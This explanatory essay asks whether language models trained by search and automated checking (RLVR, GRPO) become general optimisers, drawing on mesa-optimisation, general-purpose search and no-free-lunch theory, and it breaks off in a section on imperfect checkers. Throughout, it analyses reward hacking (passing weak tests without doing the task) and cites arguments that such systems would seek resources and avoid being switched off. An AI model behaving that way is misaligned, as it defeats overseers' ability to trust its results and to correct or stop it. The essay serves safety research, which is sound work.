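# Are AI systems trained by search and verification general optimisers, and what follows for risk?

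## How search and checking train a model, and what counts as an optimiser

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For years developers built them mostly by imitation, adjusting a neural network until it could predict enormous amounts of human writing well. Since late 2024 the leading developers have added a large amount of training in which the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. According to Lambert's textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the first successes were o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the rest of the industry soon made such training a priority.

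Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way becomes a general optimiser, meaning a system that reliably moves outcomes towards a high score on an objective, across a wide range of objectives. Some think it does. Others think it remains an imitator of human text with a little optimisation added. Still others think its behaviour is too inconsistent to count as optimising anything.

The answer matters because optimisers go wrong differently from imitators. Nobody knows how to write down a target that covers everything people care about. A system with a slightly wrong target does little harm if it is weak, but a strong one tends to find outcomes its designers did not intend, because some of those score highest on the target. An imitator can behave badly too, but mostly in ways that people do, so its operators have some idea what to look for. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*,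 a forum post from about three months after OpenAI described o1, raised this worry. Its author had hoped that laboratories would keep to pure language modelling, and called the move away from it "a concerning development".

### From predicting text to passing checks

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text. Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, store everything it has learned. A base model has learned a lot, but it is awkward to use. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because people write both.

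The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which developers collect worked examples of the behaviour they want and continue the same prediction training on them. The model is still learning by imitation, but from better-chosen material. This stage takes little compute and rarely goes wrong. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run on a few hundred worked solutions in which 313 steps raised the share of tokens the model predicted correctly from 75.4% to 93.3%.

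Many developers then tune the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would pick, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The weak point is the second network, which only approximates human preferences. With enough of this training, the model will find answers that score well but that no person would choose.

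Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces the learned judge with a verification function. This program, also called a verifier or checker, gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and no reward otherwise. Lambert, who worked on the paper, gives the example of asking a model for the sum of the primes below 20. The checker extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. In another of his examples, the model is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the checker runs the function on a few inputs and compares the outputs. Lambert recalls that the method was nearly called reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards. "Verifiable" fits better, because many different programs can pass the same tests and nobody needs to have a correct one in advance.

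The training loop samples several attempts at each of many problems, checks them, adjusts the weights to make the passing attempts more probable, and repeats. Lambert writes that this lets models "lightly search over behavior space".

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the clearest public example. The company took a base model, skipped the demonstrations, and ran the loop for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The reward depended only on a correct final answer and a required layout, not on how the model reasoned. On AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, the share of problems that the model (R1-Zero) solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

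The loop works only if some attempts succeed, because reinforcement learning builds on things the model already does occasionally. Verma's first serious run used a task that was too hard for the model, and the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. No attempt passed, so there was nothing for training to make more likely.

### One update, worked through

The adjustment step needs a rule for how much each attempt should change the model. The usual rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict how well the model will do on each problem, and compares each attempt with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares attempts at the same problem with each other.

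Take one mathematics problem and eight attempts, two of them correct. The correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones get 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each attempt then receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

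The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts with a strength of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones with a strength of 0.58. The two effects balance, since 2 × 1.73 roughly equals 6 × 0.58. The credit is coarse, because a correct attempt may contain a lucky guess or a blunder that the model later repaired, and those tokens get the same +1.73 as the good ones.

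The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows where the learning happens.

| Correct attempts | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | no update | no update |
| 1 of 8 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | no update | no update |

When a model makes a group of attempts at a problem, a rare success gets a strong push, but the model learns nothing if the attempts are all correct or all wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update from one problem equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction in weight space that makes the correct attempts more likely and the average direction that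 makes the wrong ones more likely. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, the figure is about 66%. The model therefore learns mainly from problems that it sometimes gets right, and these change as it improves.

To limit each step, the algorithm caps how far one batch can change any token's probability, typically at about 20%, and adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-AI gave that penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift from the base model but didn't limit the total drift.

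With very large groups, the division by the standard deviation makes GRPO optimise 2 arcsin √p rather than the success rate, p. Earlier work established this, and Bay and Yearick confirm it. This division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves, so some variants of the algorithm drop it. Even where nobody doubts that training optimises something, that quantity can differ slightly from the one the designers intended.

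### Search at the time of use

After training, the weights are fixed, but a user can still use computing power to search for better answers. The simplest procedure, best-of-n, draws n attempts and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, sixteen of them include at least one success about 81% of the time. (Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts.) The user benefits only if the verifier can identify a successful attempt. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a model's answers to the same question resemble one another. Bay and Yearick note that this resemblance limits how much selection can gain from extra draws.

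When there is no verifier, the user can sample several answers to a question and take the most common one. DeepSeek-AI raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% by doing this with sixteen samples per question.

The other way to search is to let the model write for longer before it answers. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. The model began to check earlier steps, start again and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly used the word "wait" more often. In *The Paradigm*, the software and machine-learning blogger jbetker (2025) says that error correction is probably the most important thing models learn from such training. When a model trained only to imitate people makes an odd mistake, it faces a situation that its human examples seldom cover, and it has had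 no practice in recovering. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because the model has to continue to an answer after making its own mistakes.

In a transcript like this, the model appears to search by proposing an idea, testing it, rejecting it and trying again. It may be searching, or it may be fluently reproducing how people write when they search. We cannot tell which from the transcript alone.

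### Three places to look for an optimiser

A good deal of the disagreement about these systems comes from people looking in different places.

The training process is an optimiser on any definition, because it searches over settings of the weights and keeps those that raise the reward. The trained network may or may not do any searching of its own when it runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a trained network that does its own optimising a mesa-optimiser, and compares training with evolution. Evolution produced both plants, which run on inherited responses, and people, who make plans. Some people plan not to have children, even though evolution selects for reproduction.

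The last place search can happen is the assembled system, meaning the network together with its tools, its verifier and the loop that connects them. Suppose a model that only imitates programmers writes a thousand versions of a program, and the system keeps the version that passes the most tests. The network is an imitator, but the whole system is searching for a high score. Its objective is written down in the tests, and people can change the tests or cut the number of attempts to ten. When the search happens inside the network, the objective isn't written down anywhere.

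Confusing the training process, the network and the assembled system leads to bad inferences both for and against optimisation. "Reinforcement learning maximises reward, so the model maximises reward" applies a claim about the training process to the network. "It only predicts the next token, so it can't be optimising" applies a fact about the network's output to the whole system. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2026) claims that most of the network's abilities came from human text. Someone might reply that an agent beat a benchmark by running hundreds of attempts through a checker, but that describes the assembled system, so both may be right.

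### Two definitions

People also mean different things by the word. One definition goes by effect. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by how well they satisfy some preference, and asking what fraction of them are at least as good as the one that the system reached. Optimisation power is the improbability of doing that well by chance, in bits:

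bits = log₂ (1 / fraction of outcomes at least as good)

A result in the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits of optimisation, and one in the best million counts as about 20. The best of about a thousand random draws will typically be in the top thousandth, so blind best-of-n selection on that scale gives about 10 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many draws. Yudkowsky's example is a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion random shufflings of letters to produce. A process that reliably produces results like that is doing something other than filtering random draws.

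The measure needs two inputs, a preference ranking and a baseline for what chance would produce, and the result depends heavily on the baseline. Byrnes gives an invented example that uses the same arithmetic. Random text accomplishes some task with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, imitation training raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Imitation then accounts for about 322 bits and reinforcement learning for about 10, which is a small share of the improvement over random text but all of the improvement over the base model. Byrnes himself points out that reinforcement learning makes the difference between a system that nearly always fails and one that nearly always works. Part of the disagreement over whether these models are "mostly" imitators is therefore about which baseline to use.

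Yudkowsky added conditions to stop the measure from applying to everything. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say it prefers heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as well. Calling a system an optimiser is useful when we can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take. An objection from a commenter on the post still has force. The measure ignores how many trials the system used, so a clever planner and a brute-force sampler that reach the same result get the same score.

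The other definition depends on a system's mechanism rather than its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very dependably, but they don't count it as an optimiser because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

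The definitions disagree in ordinary cases. A program that plays perfect checkers from a stored table of moves has a great deal of optimisation power but is not an optimiser by mechanism. A planning program that searches properly but loses every game is an optimiser by mechanism with little optimisation power. A network could resemble the table, producing good answers from learned habit without a fresh search for each problem. Researchers call this amortised optimisation. The word "optimiser" is best kept for the sense by effect, and "optimiser in the internal sense" for a system that also searches over options using its objective.

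Only the effect matters to people affected by a system's actions, but the mechanism matters for predicting those actions, especially in situations unlike training. Stored habits tend to fail there in scattered ways, while a system that computes its actions from an objective should keep pursuing that objective, even if it is the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this reasoning assumes search will come with a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

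### The argument in four premises

The case for concern can now be put fairly exactly.

1. Training by search and checking selects for whatever solves the checked problems.
2. Enough of this training, on varied enough problems, produces methods that also work for new goals.
3. The checks are imperfect, so some of what passes them is not what anybody wanted.
4. Strong pursuit of an imperfect target is dangerous.

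If all four premises hold, developers who scale up this kind of training are building general optimisers with flawed targets. Each premise needs to be tested against a different kind of evidence.

Premise 1 comes close to describing the algorithm, and R1-Zero's contest scores support it. It is unclear how much the selection adds. The rise in its single-attempt score from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model acquired new abilities, or that it became reliable at what it could already do occasionally. To distinguish these, researchers have to give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training, and compare its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once.

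The argument depends most on premise 2, which moves from the training process to the network. At this step, something that has only been optimised, like a bottle cap, could be mistaken for an optimiser. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model to chain skills it already has, such as solving a subproblem, verifying a step or revising a plan, into a "fairly general" procedure that works across many problems. jbetker reports that models trained to think hard about mathematics and programming also did much better on tests of law, biology and economics. In Byrnes's more modest account, the model has already learned the moves from human text, and reinforcement learning mainly improves its choice of when to use each one. He has not yet seen a demonstration that checkable rewards alone can get a language model to master a field far from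 anything people have thought about.

Under all of these accounts, a well-tuned sense of when to backtrack and when to press on would transfer from algebra to contract law. They differ over what to expect when the goal itself is unfamiliar. Three kinds of research bear on that question: theoretical work on whether this training favours general-purpose search, studies of what happens inside networks, and experiments on how far the training transfers. General-purpose search is a procedure that accepts a goal from a wide class and returns a plan for reaching it.

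*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents RLVR as the cure for flawed judges, because a fixed checking program leaves no learned judge to exploit. The only failure it says remains is a solution that passes without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak tests, and that failure is enough for premise 3. How common it is depends on the check. Comparing a number with 77 leaves little room for abuse, but much of the work people want from AI has no such check. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, describes current training as a mixture of checkable rewards, written marking schemes and tools, and says RLVR is rarely cleanly separated from preference training in practice. In the final reinforcement stage for R1, DeepSeek-AI had already limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to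 reward hacking, which means scoring well through a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. The evidence on this premise comes from theory about how optimisation pressure affects an imperfect measure, and from recorded cases of models exploiting one.

The fullest recent defence of premise 4 is Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026). He argues that a system that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or planning pursues whatever objective somebody managed to write in code, and that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any such objective. His argument doesn't require perfect optimisation. In his view, a system with muddled or mixed goals would be just as dangerous if none of those goals included concern for people. But he largely exempts today's language models, because he thinks their actions come mainly from imitation. He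 therefore accepts premises 3 and 4 but doubts that premise 2 is true of these models yet.

People who think the models are too erratic to optimise anything are disputing a different word, "pursuit". A model that fails in a new way on each attempt is unreliable, but it isn't repeatedly exploiting a flaw in its target. Researchers can test this by running the same task many times and checking whether the same errors recur. Other experiments change what the grader rewards, or what the model has been told about the grader, and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

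## Theory: would such training produce a general optimiser?

Premise 2 is that enough training on varied problems produces methods that also work for new goals. Theorists argued about this years before anyone trained a model like R1, mostly by asking what kind of program training tends to find. They disagree about how much a trained network would search and how far its abilities would carry over to unfamiliar problems.

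### When training favours a searcher

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective, which training rewards, from the mesa-objective, which a mesa-optimiser uses in its own search. Training only ensures that the two agree well enough on the training problems. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

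Training on some tasks does not favour mesa-optimisers. For example, a few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The best chess and Go programs of 2019, by contrast, relied on hand-written tree search, and Hubinger and colleagues think that an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something similar to play chess well.

Their main argument is about where training spends its effort. It can tune habits for each kind of situation, or it can build a searcher that works out what to do when a situation arises. Suppose training has P bits of optimisation power to spend, the environment contains N situations that each need a completely different policy, and a searcher that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) to build. Whatever training doesn't spend on the searcher goes into habits, spread across the N situations:

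bits per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose P is 10,000 and each bit of search ability takes up 100 of it. With 10 situations, using all of P for habits gives each situation 1,000 bits, while using it all for search gives each one 100. With 1,000 situations, habits give only 10 bits each, but search still gives 100 because the same searcher serves every situation. The two strategies are equal at 100 situations, and search gives more beyond that.

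Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. Bay and Yearick analysed 215,608 mathematics problems, but these need far fewer policies than that, because a few methods solve thousands of them. A habit such as trying small cases first also helps with many problems but has to be learned only once. The model leaves out such habits, and much of the present disagreement is about how much they can achieve.

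A second argument is about compression. The route through a long, complicated maze takes many turns to describe, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. If training is biased towards short programs, it might produce the general maze-solver even when it uses only one maze.

Several of the paper's other conditions fit reasoning models better than they fitted the networks of 2019. Search is easier for a system that can store intermediate results, and reasoning models write theirs down and read them back. Penalties on running time discourage search by favouring precomputed habits, but R1-Zero's reward did not depend on the length of its output. A network that predicts human behaviour may need mechanisms for reasoning about goals, which it could then reuse for its own planning. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that developers could make mesa-optimisers less likely by building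 many narrow systems instead of one broad one, but the industry has moved towards broad systems.

Training might still fail to produce a general optimiser, because it improves a network in small steps and half a search algorithm may be no better than none. Pretraining on human text probably makes this failure less likely. The text includes many passages in which people propose an idea, find the flaw and go back, so reinforcement learning can start from a rough version of this procedure and strengthen it.

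### The case for general-purpose search

johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, developed the argument further. He thought that many people doubted it because they pictured search as generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones. That method is hopeless for large problems. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion versions. If the planner can first settle where it should be after five steps, each half has only 100,000 versions, and it has 200,000 to consider in total.

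People plan in something like this second way. Someone who needs groceries notices that their calendar is tight and shops are plentiful, so they pick a free hour first and then a shop near where they will be, rather than listing possible trips. Frozen food has to go straight home, so they prefer a time at the end of the day.

The argument that training would find a general-purpose search procedure starts with the fact that such a procedure takes its goal as an input. A route-finder of this kind can get from Los Angeles to Seattle or to Sacramento. This flexibility helps even a system with only one final goal, because the procedure can solve a large problem by calling itself on smaller ones, each with its own start and destination. A search procedure with Seattle built into it couldn't do that. Pressure to solve one hard problem efficiently therefore favours a procedure that accepts new goals.

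Efficient search also needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which options to examine first. There are general ways of producing them, even though a rule that helps with mazes is no use for moderating an online debate. The best understood is to relax the problem, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier version, and using its solution as a guide to the full problem. For example, if we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line to the exit. A searcher in the real maze can then start with the openings that have the shortest straight line to the exit. The same method produces the grocery shopper's rule of starting with the calendar.

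Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is useful for planning most road trips, whatever the destination, and checking the calendar first helps a busy person plan a holiday or a dentist's appointment. A system that has learned the heuristics of one environment can therefore use them to pursue new goals there.

The last step in the argument is that training favours compact solutions. When a method uses fewer of a network's weights, more settings of the remaining weights leave it intact, so training is more likely to find it. A few general parts are more compact than many special ones, so johnswentworth concludes that training on varied problems should produce a reusable search procedure that takes an explicit objective as input. Thane Ruthenis commented that the world itself continually produces problems that agents could not have memorised,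 and johnswentworth agreed that his argument had missed this.

Most of these steps show that general-purpose search would be useful. Only the last step, about compactness, implies that training would favour it over useful alternatives, and that step has drawn the strongest criticism.

### Does gradient descent select for search?

Ivan Vendrov argued that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, does not select for inner search. He defined search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and he treated it as a matter of degree. Some algorithms may evaluate millions of candidates before they answer. People working on a hard problem evaluate perhaps a few dozen and rely mostly on abstraction and analogy. Gauss-Jordan elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, computes the answer directly,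 without considering any wrong ones.

Part of the dispute is therefore about what "search" means. For johnswentworth, any procedure that takes in a goal and returns a good plan counts as search. Vendrov objected that this would include elimination too. Whether a system compares many options or works directly may still matter for safety. Vendrov's intuition was that systems which compare many options are more brittle than equally capable direct ones, and more likely to go catastrophically wrong in new conditions.

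Vendrov's main objection was about computing budgets. Human programmers like short programs, and the shortest program for a hard problem is often a search, because a program's length doesn't depend on how long it takes to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a pack of cards shuffles it until it happens to be in order, which takes about 2.4 billion billion shuffles on average for just twenty cards. Gradient descent is constrained by computation instead of program length. In Vendrov's illustration, it looks for the weights that give the best approximate answer in at most 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. Any operation used to evaluate a bad option could have been used to make a better first guess, so he expected the result to be a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

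In a comment under johnswentworth's essay, Vendrov then conceded that general ways of producing heuristics, such as relaxation, were a strong reason to expect training to select for something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses heuristics to decide which paths to extend. He accepted that the usefulness of solving subproblems was another reason to expect this, but only for networks that feed their own output back in, which the transformers of 2022 didn't do within a single step.

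He still objected to the compactness argument. As he understood the standard explanation, training finds solutions whose weights have a small sum of squares, but a network can have such weights without having a short description. He also argued that if large networks contained compact programs, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In practice, he wrote, they could shrink it by only about a factor of two before performance collapsed.

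Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, doubted both points. He had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions go together, because training most easily finds solutions with fewer independent features. He also argued that some combinations of a network's weights may be free to vary even if engineers can't delete any single weight. Vendrov replied that a proof of the link between small weights and short descriptions would matter a lot to him. The shrinking test is weak evidence in any case, because a network that fails to compress may only show the limits of the compression method.

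Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that short formulas could generate, and the effect was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained language models, with random weights, gave higher probability to simple sequences. So networks do lean towards simple behaviour. But this evidence concerns only a network's outputs, and a network can produce a simple output without searching for it. Vendrov's point about running time also still holds, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The usefulness of relaxation and subproblems, which even Vendrov accepted, is a stronger argument for general-purpose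 search than compactness is.

A network that runs a search is not necessarily dangerous. *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization*, a forum post, distinguishes a network that searches as part of a task from one that pursues a goal in the world. Finding the largest number in a list is a search, but it gives the network no reason to make the numbers larger. The post argues that a preference for simplicity favours only the first kind, and that the second is likely when training rewards actions that change what the system encounters next. On that view, training a model on contest mathematics, where it gives one answer and the episode ends, is less worrying than training an agent to operate a computer for hours. A commenter replied that any realistic process which makes a system very powerful in one domain will probably make it powerful in many others. The commenter may be right about the system's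 abilities, but that doesn't tell us what the system would use them for.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, proposed a distinction that makes the disagreement easier to test. A direct optimiser takes a new problem and computes an answer to that particular problem. An amortised optimiser has learned a function from problems to answers and simply applies it. Let L(x, y) measure how bad answer y is for problem x. Then, in notation close to what one of his commenters suggested:

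- direct: answer(x) = the y that minimises L(x, y), computed afresh for each x
- amortised: answer(x) = f(x), where training chose f to minimise the average of L(x, f(x)) over the training problems

Learning f takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses.

A route-finder for London could learn from millions of past journeys, or it could plan each route from a street map. The two would be hard to tell apart in London, except that the learned one is faster. If both are moved to São Paulo and given its street map, the planner does as well as before. The learned one does well where its learned patterns still apply, such as favouring main roads, but some of its routes end at a river with no bridge. A new goal in London has a similar effect. If we ask for the quickest route that never turns right, the planner needs one more constraint,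 while the learned route-finder has seen few journeys of that kind.

The difference matters when the target is flawed. Suppose the score counts only minutes and the map doesn't mark private roads. The planner will cut through private estates in both cities whenever this saves time. The habitual route-finder may do this in London if training rewarded it there, but there is no reason to expect it to search for routes through private estates in São Paulo.

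Millidge concludes that a direct optimiser with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, while an amortised one can only go as far as its learned function generalises. Extra computing power makes an amortised system a better model of its training data. He uses this to explain why nobody can get a solution to AI alignment by asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. The training data contains no such textbook, only people's guesses about what one might say, so a better model of the data imitates those guesses better.

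Real systems often combine direct and amortised optimisation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used trained neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to choose a move. People plan when a problem is new and they have the energy, and otherwise act on habit. Millidge expected advanced AI to be a mixture too, but mostly amortised.

In these terms, a mesa-optimiser is a direct optimiser that has formed inside an amortised one. The habitual route-finder would contain one if it had learned to read the map and plan. Millidge thought such a search would be hard to fit into one forward pass, the fixed sequence of operations by which a network produces a single token, because the sequence does not allow long loops or branching. But he noted that a search could form across many passes if earlier ones left information for later ones. He already saw written chains of thought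 as a very basic form of planning.

Reinforcement learning has since greatly lengthened those chains, which weakens both Millidge's and Vendrov's objections. At 50 sequential steps per token, a model writing a 2,000-token response takes 100,000 sequential steps, and it can record intermediate results in its text. The theoretical case against search now applies mainly to the computation of a single token. The written reasoning is therefore the most likely place to find search, although studies have also found some planning in network internals.

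Amortisation is also less reassuring when the training data no longer comes from humans. One of Millidge's commenters pointed out that an amortised system will learn whatever unwanted solutions are in its data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, that data is the model's own successful attempts. Each round of training is in effect a small direct search. The network learns to reproduce the results, and the next round starts from the improved network. After enough rounds, a network that does no search at runtime can have learned solutions that no person wrote, including some that exploit the checker. An amortised system therefore need not be human-like, and describing these models as imitators is incomplete without saying what they imitate.

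### Why no free lunch does not settle the matter

Some people think that a theorem makes general optimisers impossible. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set X of candidate solutions and a finite set Y of scores. A problem f gives every candidate a score. An algorithm picks a candidate that it hasn't tried, learns its score, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick the next. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of steps m and any sequence of scores d, they proved that

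Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible problem f. If all problems are equally likely, every algorithm therefore does equally well on average, by any measure based on the scores it finds. An algorithm that always climbs towards higher scores is no better at finding the highest one than an algorithm that always descends, or one that picks at random.

A small example shows both the no-free-lunch result and its limits. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint use four candidates that each score 0 or 1, which gives sixteen possible problems. Take the four problems in which exactly one candidate scores 1. Whatever order an algorithm tries the candidates in, it finds the winner on the first attempt in one problem, the second in another, and so on up to the fourth, so it needs 2.5 attempts on average. Now suppose that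 the fourth candidate never wins. That one fact is enough to make some algorithms better than others. An algorithm that tries the fourth candidate last needs 2 attempts on average, while one that tries it first needs 3.

When the problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which candidates get which scores in any of its problems always gives a problem that is also in the set. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of those sixteen problems are closed in this way. They also show that a set is not closed if its problems obey some limit on how sharply scores can change between neighbouring candidates. Route-finding has such a limit, since moving the destination one street along usually changes the journey by a minute or two. Shuffling the travel times between all the addresses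 in London would break that limit, so the result would no longer describe a city.

The world's structure isn't quite enough to defend the idea of a general optimiser. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that he and Macready assumed all problems are equally likely only as a mathematical tool, and never meant to claim that they are. But he also warns that pointing to structure in the world doesn't justify any particular algorithm. An algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is used on, and the world could be structured in a way that makes it do badly.

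The question is then whether neural networks suit the kinds of structure that real problems have. Goldblum and colleagues give evidence that they do, at least for prediction. They applied networks designed for images to tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, arranged as if they were pictures. The networks still found regularities in the labels, although the tables had no spatial structure. The bias towards simplicity that helps these networks with photographs apparently also helps them with data of other kinds.

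Search for the best option is harder than prediction. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) assumes that computer programs generate the problems, with shorter programs more likely. It proves that some algorithms do better than others under this assumption, but that no computable algorithm can do much better than random at finding the maximum. A problem in which every candidate except one scores 0 is very simple to describe, but a score of 0 doesn't show which of the remaining candidates is best. Simplicity alone therefore helps little, and a search algorithm needs either scores that show partial progress or information besides the scores.

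Planners usually have such information. The theorem covers black-box search, in which an algorithm learns about a problem only by trying complete candidates. Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude branch and bound, a method that rules out groups of solutions by evaluating partial ones. The methods johnswentworth describes exploit structure in the same way. For example, a route-finder that uses a map and splits the journey into stages isn't doing black-box search. Johnswentworth never claimed that such methods would solve every possible problem.

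The theorem rules out a universal optimiser, one that beats the alternatives on all possible problems taken together, but allows a general one that is good at the wide range of structured problems people care about. The Decoder reported a public exchange about this difference in December 2025. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had dismissed the idea of general intelligence, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the theorem limits any finite system.

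### What an experiment could check

None of these arguments shows what gradient descent actually finds, but they do lead to different expectations.

| Test | General-purpose search | Amortised habits |
|---|---|---|
| New goal in a familiar setting | Performance falls little | Performance falls as the goal gets further from those in training |
| More reasoning on an unfamiliar problem | Answers keep improving | Answers soon stop improving |
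| Flawed target in a new setting | The model finds new ways to exploit the flaw | Exploits from training may recur, and other errors are scattered |
| Longer training on varied tasks | Transfer may jump once the model has learned to search | Transfer improves gradually |

The first test is the most informative because johnswentworth makes a specific prediction about it. If heuristics depend more on the setting than on the goal, a model should do better with a new goal in a familiar setting than with a familiar goal in a new setting. An experimenter could take a model whose training had only rewarded making programs faster, let it practise on one large program, and then ask it to make that program smaller.

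In the second test, the experimenter has to allow only one attempt and give no feedback, because best-of-n selection also improves a habitual system's results. Comparing the model with and without written reasoning would also help show where any search happens. If it happens in the text, the model should lose most of its advantage on unfamiliar problems when it has to answer immediately.

On the third, some researchers expect scattered errors for the more general reason that optimisers are rare among all the systems a network could become. The fourth comes from johnswentworth's suggestion that a system might quickly become much more capable when it first learns to search, especially if it already has many of the heuristics. Millidge expected sudden jumps to be much less likely in amortised systems. Researchers could study network internals to look for the reusable search procedure. If it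 exists, developers might be able to redirect it towards a goal of their choosing.

All of these tests depend on knowing what is unfamiliar to the model, which is hard to establish for a network trained on much of the internet and then on millions of its own attempts. A system that plans on some problems and relies on habit on others would also give mixed results. *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* similarly points out that a network may behave as an optimiser on some inputs and not on others. Experimenters will learn more by measuring how performance changes as problems become less like those in training than by looking for a yes-or-no answer.

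## Theory: what strong optimisation does to an imperfect check

Premises 3 and 4 are that checks are imperfect and that strong pursuit of an imperfect target is dangerous. Much of the theory applies whether a network plans or acts on habit, because it requires only a process that keeps whatever passes the check. Training is such a process, and so is a best-of-n loop around a network that does no search itself.

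### When correct answers are rarer than the checker's mistakes

Suppose a model attempts a task many times. One attempt in 1,000 is correct and the checker accepts it, while one in 10,000 is wrong but also accepted. In a million attempts, the checker then accepts about 1,000 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong.

On a harder task, where only one attempt in a million is correct, a million attempts produce about one correct answer and still about 100 wrong ones that pass the same checker. About 99% of the accepted answers are therefore wrong. The checker still rejects 9,999 of every 10,000 wrong answers, but correct answers are now much rarer than its mistakes.

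Drawing more attempts doesn't solve this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If the system makes n independent attempts and submits a random one of those that pass, then

chance of a correct final answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

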